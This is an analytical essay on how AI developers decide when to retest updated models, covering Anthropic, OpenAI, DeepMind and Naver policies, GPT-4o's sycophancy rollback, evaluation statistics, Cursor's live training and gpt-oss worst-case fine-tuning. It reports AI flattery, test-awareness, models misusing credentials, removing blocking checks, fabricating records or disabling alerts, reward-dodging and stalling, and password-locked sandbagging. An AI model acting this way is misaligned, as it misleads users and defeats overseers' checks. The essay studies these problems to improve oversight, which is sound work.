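Anthropic explained the changes in a review of its first year under the policy. It had finished its most recent evaluations three days late, and the extra time had improved them. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. In one subject, the tests were not designed to show a sixfold buffer, because Anthropic could not predict buffers with confidence using its methods. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also found that the three-month schedule had led its teams to favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

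### How small updates add up

Suppose a developer fully assesses a model and then releases fifteen updates, each 10 percent better than the one before in effective compute. The combined gain is

1.1¹⁵ ≈ 4.2

If each update raises the level by 10 percent over the previous one, the fourteenth update reaches 3.8 times the level of the assessed model, just short of Anthropic's trigger, and the fifteenth crosses it. A rule that compared each update only with its predecessor would never trigger a retest, because each change would be only 10 percent.

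Version 2.2 avoided this problem by measuring from the last comprehensively assessed model, so the baseline moved only after Anthropic had examined the new model. The trigger therefore limited how far capability could rise between examinations, unlike SALT II's silo clause, which limited total growth. Anthropic checked total growth against its capability thresholds, which did not depend on what the previous model could do.

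Measurement errors weaken this protection. If an estimate of effective compute can be too low by a factor of 1.5, a model measured at 3.9x could be at almost 6x. When a model came out just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow less than the usual 4x before the next assessment, which would help if the company knew how close the model was.

### Risk Reports in place of the trigger

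Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and removed the fourfold trigger. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. It must describe each model's evaluations, the safeguards, and the reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks.

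The company must also publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already publicly analysed. For models that only its own staff use, it must publish an analysis if it determines that a model poses significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days from that determination to publish. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

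The new baseline has a possible weakness, because an analysis in a system card, the document that Anthropic publishes with a new model, is enough to add that model to it. If every update came with a short analysis, the baseline could advance with every release, and possibly none of the fifteen updates in the example would count as significantly more capable than the one before. The regular Risk Reports limit how long this can continue. But a report can leave out models released in the 30 days before its publication, so a model released at the start of that period could wait about seven months to appear in one.

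A calendar rule may work about as well as the old trigger under ordinary conditions, but it offers less protection as capability rises faster. Version 2.2 estimated that training computation had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year and that better training methods had added a factor of 2.8, for a combined gain of nearly 12x a year. At that rate, a 4x gain would take a little under seven months, so a six-month schedule would require a retest slightly sooner than the old trigger. If two years of progress arrived in one year, which is how version 2.2 described a dramatic acceleration, a 4x gain would take less than three and a half months, and a six-month schedule would allow a gain of nearly 12x between tests.

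Anthropic doesn't seem to have told readers that it was dropping the trigger. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their safety policies, found that the announcement of version 3.0 gave the new reporting schedule but didn't mention the end of the fourfold rule. Zhu's September 2026 collection of published versions ends with version 3.4.

Anthropic gave two general reasons for the rewrite. First, it argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful rivals carried on. That may explain why it loosened its promises to pause, but not why it dropped a testing trigger, since a company can test its models whatever its rivals do. The second reason is more relevant to the trigger. Anthropic said that it could not specify far in advance which evaluations would show that a model had become dangerous, and that detailed lists of requirements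 had proved too rigid. It now prefers to require a strong argument for safety. It has also had trouble defining its own thresholds and revised the one for automated AI research in both April and July 2026.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Naver

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from 2025, has two main levels of concern. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a combination of automated tests and deeper reviews.

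Zhu points to a footnote on modified models. Under this footnote, if a model is below the High threshold, versions that a developer makes from it by fine-tuning, distillation (training a smaller model on its answers) or compression ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This is reasonable for compression, since a compressed copy rarely does more than the original, but fine-tuning can add capabilities, as R1-Zero showed.

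Small rounds of fine-tuning could also push a model past the High threshold. Suppose that threshold is a score of 100, the original model scores 90, and each round raises the score by 3 percent. The model would score about 98 after three rounds and about 101 after four. If OpenAI applied the footnote to each version's immediate parent, the fourth-round model would qualify for the exemption because its parent was still below High. The word "ordinarily" leaves room for exceptions, and an exemption from extra safeguards does not rule out testing. But the exemption depends on the assumption that a modified model stays close to its parent, which a test would need to establish.

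OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life, including after release. This allows the company to retest an updated model but does not require it to.

OpenAI has been moving its checks earlier. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began revising its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would cover the kind of training that Anthropic's fourfold rule missed. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, which are complete evidence-based arguments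 about risk.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in isolated test environments. During internal deployment, staff test whether it behaves as intended and monitor it closely. For external deployment, OpenAI adds protections against large-scale misuse.

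A stage review can catch risks that a comparison of weights would miss, because a model can affect much more when it moves from a sealed test environment to employees' computers, even if its weights stay the same. Once the model is on public sale, it has passed the last stage, so a later update needs either to go through the stages itself or to have a separate trigger for retesting.

The table compares these rules with those of Google DeepMind and Naver, a South Korean internet company. The entries for those two developers come from policy texts that Zhu quotes.

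| Policy | What prompts a new assessment | Baseline | Safety margin | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | A 4x gain in effective compute, six months of later improvements, or the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement | The last comprehensively assessed model | Room for foreseeable improvements, but no number | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
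| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Three to six months, or a model that is significantly more capable or risky | All models whose risks the company has publicly analysed | No number | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI (2025–26) | A move to internal or external use | For a fine-tuned version, the original's risk level | No number in the fine-tuning footnote | OpenAI's leadership |
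| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | The company "may" update its safety case if it considers this necessary | The existing safety case | No number in this clause | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Naver (2024) | Three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | Presumably the last evaluated version | No number apart from the trigger | Naver |

Naver's old rule resembled Anthropic's first one. It required a retest every quarter, or sooner if progress passed a numerical threshold. In 2026 Naver replaced it with separate criteria for a system's context, use and impact. These criteria could cover a harmless model that a customer uses dangerously, which a performance trigger would miss, but they include no number that an outsider can check.

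DeepMind's policy also became less exact. In an earlier version, the company said it *would* update a safety case through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail. That version also named three decision-making councils, while the newer one refers to a governance function. For one threshold on automated AI research, the earlier version gave the example of the pace of progress doubling from 2020–2024 rates. DeepMind removed the example and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" the definitions.

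All five rules leave the decision inside the company. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the group then advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to release. The leadership can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees its decisions. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults, must also approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already create similar risks.

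### What outside studies found

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria. Zhu calls the paper the most thorough assessment of these policies so far. Their scores describe each policy at one moment. Stelling, Murray and colleagues noted that when a developer publishes no list of changes, outsiders cannot tell whether it has adapted its policy or weakened it.

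Zhu tried to measure that problem. Zhu collected the published versions of twelve developers' policies and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven of the developers, commitment by commitment. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act or how strongly it bound the company. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn about it.

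Eight of the twelve pairs came with such an account, and they contained 392 material changes. For 64 percent of these changes, readers could not learn from the account what had changed and in which direction. This includes changes that were described only vaguely, such as a new reporting schedule with no mention of the old trigger. The accounts omitted 30 percent of the changes entirely.

Across all twelve pairs, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to clearly identify 70 percent of these changes, compared with 52 percent of improvements. But if a vague mention counts as disclosure, the difference nearly disappears, with 33 percent of these changes and 30 percent of improvements undisclosed. The study therefore gives some evidence that companies describe these changes less clearly than improvements,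 but little that they hide them completely.

These results call for some caution because Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for both the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models' coding often differed from Zhu's on whether an account had announced a change clearly or only vaguely, which makes the 64 percent figure less certain. The 30 percent figure is more reliable because the codings matched in 94 percent of cases on whether the account had pointed to the change at all. A "weakened" commitment also does not always make a company less safe. A switch from quarterly to half-yearly testing would count as weaker even if the tests became much better, as Anthropic claims its tests did.

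Sixty-nine of the material changes were to commitments about triggers and thresholds, and Zhu found that developers repeatedly removed the numbers from these commitments. For instance, Elon Musk's company xAI had promised to release only models that were dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. It replaced this promise with a general description of acceptable risk and published no account of the change.

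These revisions make the policy itself a second moving baseline. An auditor who checks a company only against its current policy will accept every earlier weakening without noticing it. Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the policy would partly meet this proposal. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, which made 86 material changes.

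### The dispute over fixed numbers

Developers have a reasonable case for flexible triggers. A test chosen in advance can miss an unforeseen risk or give a false alarm. A numerical threshold such as 4x is only as accurate as the measurement behind it. A deadline meant to guarantee testing can also make it worse, as when Anthropic's teams had to choose between finishing on time and testing properly.

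Judgement can also lead to more testing than a rule requires. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said such conclusions were becoming harder to reach with confidence. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, and it had promised one for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5. Because the baseline is a named model, a series of small updates would still require a report once their combined effect clearly exceeded it.

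The case for fixed triggers is that a full evaluation can delay a release, and the executives who decide whether a model is "significantly" better also want to release it. The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A fixed number doesn't remove that pressure, but it makes it easier to see when a company has given in. Because Anthropic's policy set a deadline, the public knows that the company once finished its evaluations three days late, whereas nobody could establish that it was three days late in noticing a significant improvement.

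Fixed triggers and discretion can work together, as they did in Version 2.2, which had fixed triggers for an assessment and let an officer order one sooner. Its preliminary tests were automated, so a company could run them often and save full assessments for models that had changed considerably. Rushed testing is therefore a reason to allow more time between full assessments, but a weak reason to have no numerical trigger. Doubts about effective compute are more serious, because a faulty measure could stay below 4x while a model became much more dangerous. Anthropic could have addressed these doubts by adding a second measure, such as a fixed rise in the success rate on dangerous tasks. Even then, a trigger responds only to what its tests can detect, a problem OpenAI encountered with GPT-4o in April 2025.

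Numerical triggers would also make outside checks more useful. In both versions of its policy, Anthropic promises to have a third party review about once a year whether it followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Under version 2.2, a reviewer could tell from the date of the last comprehensive assessment and the estimate of effective compute whether a new assessment was due. Under version 3.4, the reviewer can still check the dates of the Risk Reports. But if Anthropic decides between reports that a new model is not significantly more capable, the reviewer can confirm only that someone made the decision.

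## GPT-4o's April 2025 update: what testing after each change can catch

A developer could avoid the argument over triggers by testing every update before release. OpenAI did roughly this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update went through the company's checks, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model had started flattering people.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it admitted that the model had also encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

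### What changed in training

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked it.

The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

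A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 70 percent of the total, the honest answer scores 7.1 and the flattering one 6.2. If its share falls to 50 percent, the honest answer scores 6.5 and the flattering one 7, so training starts to favor flattery.

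### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before the release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged its behaviour | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus sensitive subjects such as suicide | Nothing that stopped the release |
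| Trial with a small group of users | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured flattery directly. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had turned that work into a test that a release had to pass. OpenAI had not told its expert testers to look for flattery, and some of them worried more about the model's tone and style.

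The user trial was also weak because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well. OpenAI put the good test results ahead of a few testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

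OpenAI then added flattery to its pre-release tests and promised that behaviour problems could block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers. It listed "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" among its lessons and said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

GPT-4o could already write insincere praise when asked, and the update made it do so unprompted. This was a change in inclination, not capability, so the episode is not evidence that OpenAI's testers missed a dangerous new ability. But capability tests can also miss changes they don't measure. If evaluators test only a model's chemistry and an update improves its hacking, the chemistry score will not change and the update will look harmless.

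### Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview

Even a test of the right ability may be too small to detect a change. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Those attempts used an early checkpoint. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had completed the attack in 6 of 10. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimate of what frontier AI can do.

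The success rate doubled, but ten attempts are very few. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, asks how often chance alone would produce a difference this large. There were 9 successes in 20 attempts. If the two checkpoints were equally good, those 9 successes could have fallen anywhere among the 20 attempts, which gives 167,960 possible arrangements. In 62,120 of them, the split between the checkpoints is at least as uneven as 6 to 3, in either direction. So

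*p* = 62,120 / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

Chance would produce a gap this wide more than a third of the time. Researchers usually want *p* below 0.05 before they claim a difference, and the newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes out of 10 to reach that threshold.

The newer checkpoint was probably better, but the runs of The Last Ones can't establish that alone. With ten attempts each, a real improvement from 30 to 60 percent would be statistically significant on Fisher's test only about one time in eight. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the older one had never completed it. If the older checkpoint also had ten attempts, a combined test of both simulations gives a *p* of about 0.07.

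A rough formula for the number of attempts each version needs is

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the old and new success rates. The figure 7.85 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The last column assumes that each attempt uses AISI's full budget of 100 million tokens.

| Old rate | New rate | Attempts per version | Tokens per version |
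|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 39 | 3.9 billion |
| 30% | 40% | 353 | 35 billion |
| 30% | 35% | 1,374 | 137 billion |
| 30% | 31% | about 33,000 | 3.3 trillion |

Fisher's test is more conservative than the formula and requires about 49 attempts for the first row. AISI would therefore have needed about five times as many attempts as it ran to have a good chance of confirming a doubling.

Suppose each attempt costs $100, so testing one ability with fifty attempts costs $5,000. That is trivial for a large developer that updates its model every few months. If the developer ships a new version every five hours, testing each one costs about $24,000 a day, or nearly $9 million a year.

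False alarms also accumulate. If a developer tests 20 harmless updates, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, it has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. It would need nearly twice as many attempts per update to bring the overall risk back to about 5 percent.

Occasional tests against a fixed baseline take far fewer attempts than testing every update, though they find gains late. If each update adds one percentage point to a 30 percent success rate, no practical test will distinguish any version from the one before it. After thirty updates the rate is 60 percent, and fifty attempts with the latest version and fifty with the original will probably reveal the gain. Evaluators can also learn more from each attempt by counting the steps completed, as AISI does.

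Rule-writers should consider who has the burden of proof when a test is inconclusive. If a rule requires a review only when a test finds a statistically significant change, a developer can avoid the review by running a small test. A rule that made the developer show that any gain was below, say, ten points would encourage larger tests instead, but the developer would need to run several hundred attempts.

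The first checkpoint's three successes were enough to show that it could complete the attack, so a regulator worried about that ability needn't wait to learn whether the second checkpoint was better. Ten failures in a row would have been weaker evidence that the checkpoint couldn't complete the attack, since its true success rate could still have been as high as about 26 percent.

### Tests that stop working

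Running a test more times can't reveal further improvement once a model already gets the top score. AISI's main set of cyber tasks includes only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even under a tight token limit. A later version could be far better and get the same score. AISI is building harder simulations, including some with active defenders, but whenever it replaces a test, it loses part of the comparison with older models.

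Repeated use can also spoil a test, because its questions may end up in training data. Business Standard reports that Anthropic raised this problem in a November 2026 paper and recommended new and varied questions. Anthropic also warned that single-question tests miss what a model will do over a long conversation, such as gradually helping a user who disguises a romance scam as advice for a widowed relative. Its solution is to have a second AI model play the user and respond to each answer. This is more realistic, but the conversations differ from one run to the next, so evaluators presumably need more runs to detect a small change.

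Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that each generation of models recognises tests more easily, for instance by noticing invented data or obstacles that seem too convenient. A model may therefore recognise a test environment that its predecessor took to be real. The same test then no longer measures the same thing in both versions, which undermines retesting.

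Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how often six OpenAI models heeded warnings in a safety test with how often they did so in similar situations in real use. All six heeded warnings less often in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points according to Infobae. One might expect the opposite, that models would behave better when they think someone is watching.

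This seems to be because the models often guessed wrongly what the test was for. When a model correctly worked out that it should heed the warning, it succeeded 61 percent of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded only 23 percent of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen also found in an experiment that telling the models they were in a test made no significant difference to their scores, while telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the scores substantially in opposite directions.

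The study shows that a score can fall or rise after an update because the new version interprets the test differently. It isn't evidence that models hide their abilities, because it concerns what models are inclined to do and its test situations only approximately matched real ones.

A simpler problem arises when a developer keeps training a model after evaluators have tested a checkpoint. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report, cites a former OpenAI employee who called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the tested checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may well be true, but only a test could confirm it. The remedy is to repeat the main tests on the final version, but that takes time. According to the same report, testers had only days to examine o3, compared with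 six months for GPT-4.

### Fixed tests, observation and audits

OpenAI no longer relies on fixed tests alone to measure alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The company's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes combining these tests with monitoring during training and use, and with adversarial audits.

Fixed tests, such as the flattery test OpenAI added after April 2025, are good at catching a known problem when it returns. RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI admitted such tests cover only known risks in chosen settings.

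Observation can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, as it did with GPT-4o, but only after people have started using the model. OpenAI can reduce the harm by watching its own staff use a model before releasing it. Infobae recounts an internal case in which a user told an AI agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent interpreted this as covering security alerts and switched them off. In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing internal use of another model after broadly similar incidents. OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen, and found that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in use.

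Observing conversations with users is less useful for detecting dangerous capabilities. Most users never try to break into a company network, so a model could become much better at it without anyone noticing from ordinary conversations.

In an adversarial audit, AI agents use a lot of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave. According to Infobae, OpenAI's audits found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress and invented records without telling the user. An audit can find a rare failure that a fixed test would miss. But its results depend on the auditors' access and resources, as RBC-Ukraine reports, and it doesn't show how often the failure happens in practice. This makes it hard to compare versions using audits. If an audit finds three problems in the old model and five in the new one, the new model may be worse or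 the auditors may have searched harder.

### Models that learn while in use

Testing after each change assumes that a version stays the same long enough for someone to test it. That would not be true of a model that learns continually, because it keeps adjusting its weights as people use it, and every evaluation therefore describes an earlier version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay compares such an evaluation to a driving test for a car that rebuilds its own engine afterwards.

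Continual learning could also damage a model's safety training. Neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new, and the training to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else. Constant testing would not necessarily solve this, because the model could learn from the tests and get better at passing them.

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, by law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025), states that no laboratory had yet released a general-purpose model that learns from everyday use as a person does. Some narrower products come close. The paper notes that the coding company Cursor was updating Tab, its code-completion model, several times a day.

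Cursor has since applied a similar method to Composer, a more powerful model that writes and edits code as an agent. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor described the method in March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from real sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards and trains the model on them. It says this can produce a new checkpoint every five hours. Composer's weights don't change during a conversation, so it still has distinct versions that someone could test, but at that rate there could be more than 1,700 of them a year.

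The measured gains were small. According to a summary on daily.dev, Composer's edits survived 2.28 percent more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. If half of all edits survived before, the survival rate rose to about 51.1 percent, and by the formula above, Cursor would need about 30,000 edits from each version to detect that change. A popular product can collect that many quickly. Outside safety evaluators can run far fewer simulated network attacks, so they can miss large changes in what the model can do even when the developer can detect tiny improvements in what customers like.

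Live training also taught Composer to issue broken commands when a real attempt might have earned a penalty, and to put off difficult edits by asking unnecessary questions. Like GPT-4o's flattery, these are changes in what the model tends to do, and they too came from rewards based on users' reactions. Cursor noticed them in data about how well the product worked, where a new ability that made customers happy would not have stood out as a fault.

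Cursor has a good reason to train on real sessions. Federico Cassano, who works on Composer, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in each. Live use gives more realistic evidence than a test, but only once customers are already using the model.

### Drift limits, update logs and continuous certification

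If the drift limit from the first section applied to the weights, it could miss a gain in capability, because training just 13 numbers can noticeably improve a model's mathematics. Applying it to test results would require the large samples calculated above. The choice of baseline would also matter even more than usual, because with an update every five hours, a limit of 0.1 percent per update would allow nearly a sixfold change in a year if each version became the baseline for the next.

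Update logs would record what a model learned from and when. After an accident, investigators could use them to find when the model's behaviour changed, and the developer could go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Logs would be less useful for preventing accidents, because nobody can reliably predict which abilities a model will gain from billions of tokens of other people's code.

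Continuous certification would replace one-off approval with constant monitoring by a regulator. It could catch a change sooner than an annual review if the regulator had cheap, sensitive tests that were hidden from the training process. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay suggests that evaluators might instead look inside the model after each update to check that the mechanisms behind its refusals still work. The tools for this don't exist yet, according to the essay. They would also have to find new abilities, which seems harder than confirming old safeguards because nobody knows in advance what to look for.

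For a product like Composer, a simpler arrangement might be enough. The company could keep training every few hours but release a version only once a week, after testing it. Customers would get improvements a few days later, and evaluators would have a fixed model to examine.

Testing after each change would not work if each customer's copy learned separately. As Wilf-Townsend points out, there would then be at least as many models as users. A copy in a pharmaceutical company's laboratory might gradually acquire knowledge that the original lacked, and the user who caused the change would usually understand it less well than the developer would. Regulators could monitor individual copies, which would mean looking at people's private work, or they could restrict what developers allow their models to learn.

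## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing the worst fine-tuned version before release

A frozen-design rule depends on someone controlling the design. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, train the model further and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't inspect it or take it back.

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a pair of language models with public weights and a licence that permits almost any use. The larger model has 117 billion weights but can run on a single high-end chip. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested the result. The company used their findings to decide whether to publish the weights.

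*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier open-weight developers for mainly reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates describe the inclination of the released version, which an attacker has no reason to keep unchanged. In the notation of the first section, OpenAI couldn't limit *e*, the distance that others might move the model from *d₀*, so it tried to estimate the highest capability *C* that an attacker could reach.

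### How OpenAI built the worst version

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had expert staff, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is generous, given that training the larger model took 2.1 million GPU hours, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At $2 an hour, this would cost $4.2 million.

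The researchers first removed the model's refusals and then used reinforcement learning to improve it in each subject. They trained the biology version to answer specialist questions using a web browser, and the hacking version to solve 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI left out a third subject, AI self-improvement, because it thought the model was far from dangerous there and unlikely to get much closer through fine-tuning.

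OpenAI compared the results with human experts' scores, where it had them, and with those of its own closed model o3, which it had judged to be below the High level of its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also tested three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. It did not fine-tune these three, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over them.

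| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Knowledge of the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit knowledge | Obscure practical knowledge, in multiple-choice form | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the higher benchmark | Below both |
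| TroubleshootingBench | Finding mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below the expert |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Breaking into vulnerable programs | None | 3 points below o3 |
| Cyber ranges | Complete attacks on simulated networks | None | 0% without hints, like every other model |

The fine-tuned model did much better in biology than the released one, mostly because it no longer refused requests and had learned to use the browser well. It generally scored below o3. On tacit knowledge, Wallace and colleagues put it one point ahead of o3, while OpenAI's model card puts o3 first. The results may differ because the study used a near-final checkpoint and the card used the release version.

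Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking. The model managed its time badly, mishandled tools and gave up too early, and it had already been trained extensively in such general skills. The researchers also trained it on a stronger model's successful answers and had it choose among several possible next steps, but no extra method added more than four percentage points.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either subject. The company also found that existing open-weight models scored close to the fine-tuned model on most biology tests, and it published the gpt-oss weights.

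Written out in full, the case for release looks like this:

1. OpenAI's fine-tuned version stayed below the danger threshold.
2. Outsiders cannot fine-tune the model much better than OpenAI did.
3. Methods will not improve enough during the model's life to carry it over the threshold.
4. The tests measure the harm that matters.
5. Therefore, releasing the weights will not give attackers a dangerously capable model.

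### Whether an outsider could do better

OpenAI has some of the best training methods, and few attackers could match them. But its experiment can only establish a minimum for how capable a fine-tuned version could be. If OpenAI's version scores 50, another version might still score 60.

Earlier evidence suggests that fine-tuning is a good way to uncover hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, such as "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" They knew how well each model performed with the password, so they could measure how much of that ability fine-tuning recovered without it. Fine-tuning on a few good worked answers often recovered all of it. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but fine-tuning was less reliable when nobody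 could supply good answers, which might happen when a model knows more than its testers.

The hacking experiment on gpt-oss shows another limit. The researchers had good answers from a stronger model, and training on them still didn't help. Perhaps gpt-oss lacked the underlying ability, or perhaps the training set was too small. In a password-locked model, researchers know what is there to find. With gpt-oss, a failed attempt at fine-tuning leaves both explanations open. (Whether reinforcement learning can create abilities or only bring them out is also in dispute, as the section on DeepSeek-R1-Zero explained.)

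Wallace and colleagues say they might have fallen short of the worst case because their training sets were fairly small, their harnesses were simple, and they did not try further pre-training on material that OpenAI had filtered out. The last omission could matter because *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning may restore abilities that filtering was meant to keep out of specialised biology models.

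OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method: SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks; Daniel Kang, a computer scientist; and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered urgent. Among other changes, it added training data on laboratory procedures and introduced TroubleshootingBench.

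None of the reviewers repeated the fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explained that such experiments need infrastructure and expertise that are rare outside large AI companies. This explanation is reasonable and supports the claim that few attackers could outdo OpenAI. But it also means outsiders had to rely largely on OpenAI's account of how hard it had tried, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to stop trying early.

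The review had a narrow scope. According to METR (2025), OpenAI wanted recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR to consider anyone with more resources than the attacker OpenAI had imagined. METR gives the example of a better-resourced biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and publishes the new weights. An attacker could then start from the improved version without paying for the training.

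### Leaving room for later methods

OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the methods of mid-2025, but people can keep copies of the weights for as long as they like. A developer therefore needs a safety margin. If *Ĉ* is the best score that its own fine-tuned version reached, *T* is the danger threshold and *m* is the margin for everything the developer missed or that others will invent, it should publish the weights only if

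*Ĉ* + *m* < *T*

Suppose the threshold is 60, the fine-tuned model scores 50, and better methods add four points a year. The model would reach the threshold in two and a half years. A company that kept the weights private could retest the model after two years and restrict access, but a company that published them would have needed to set the margin correctly when it released them.

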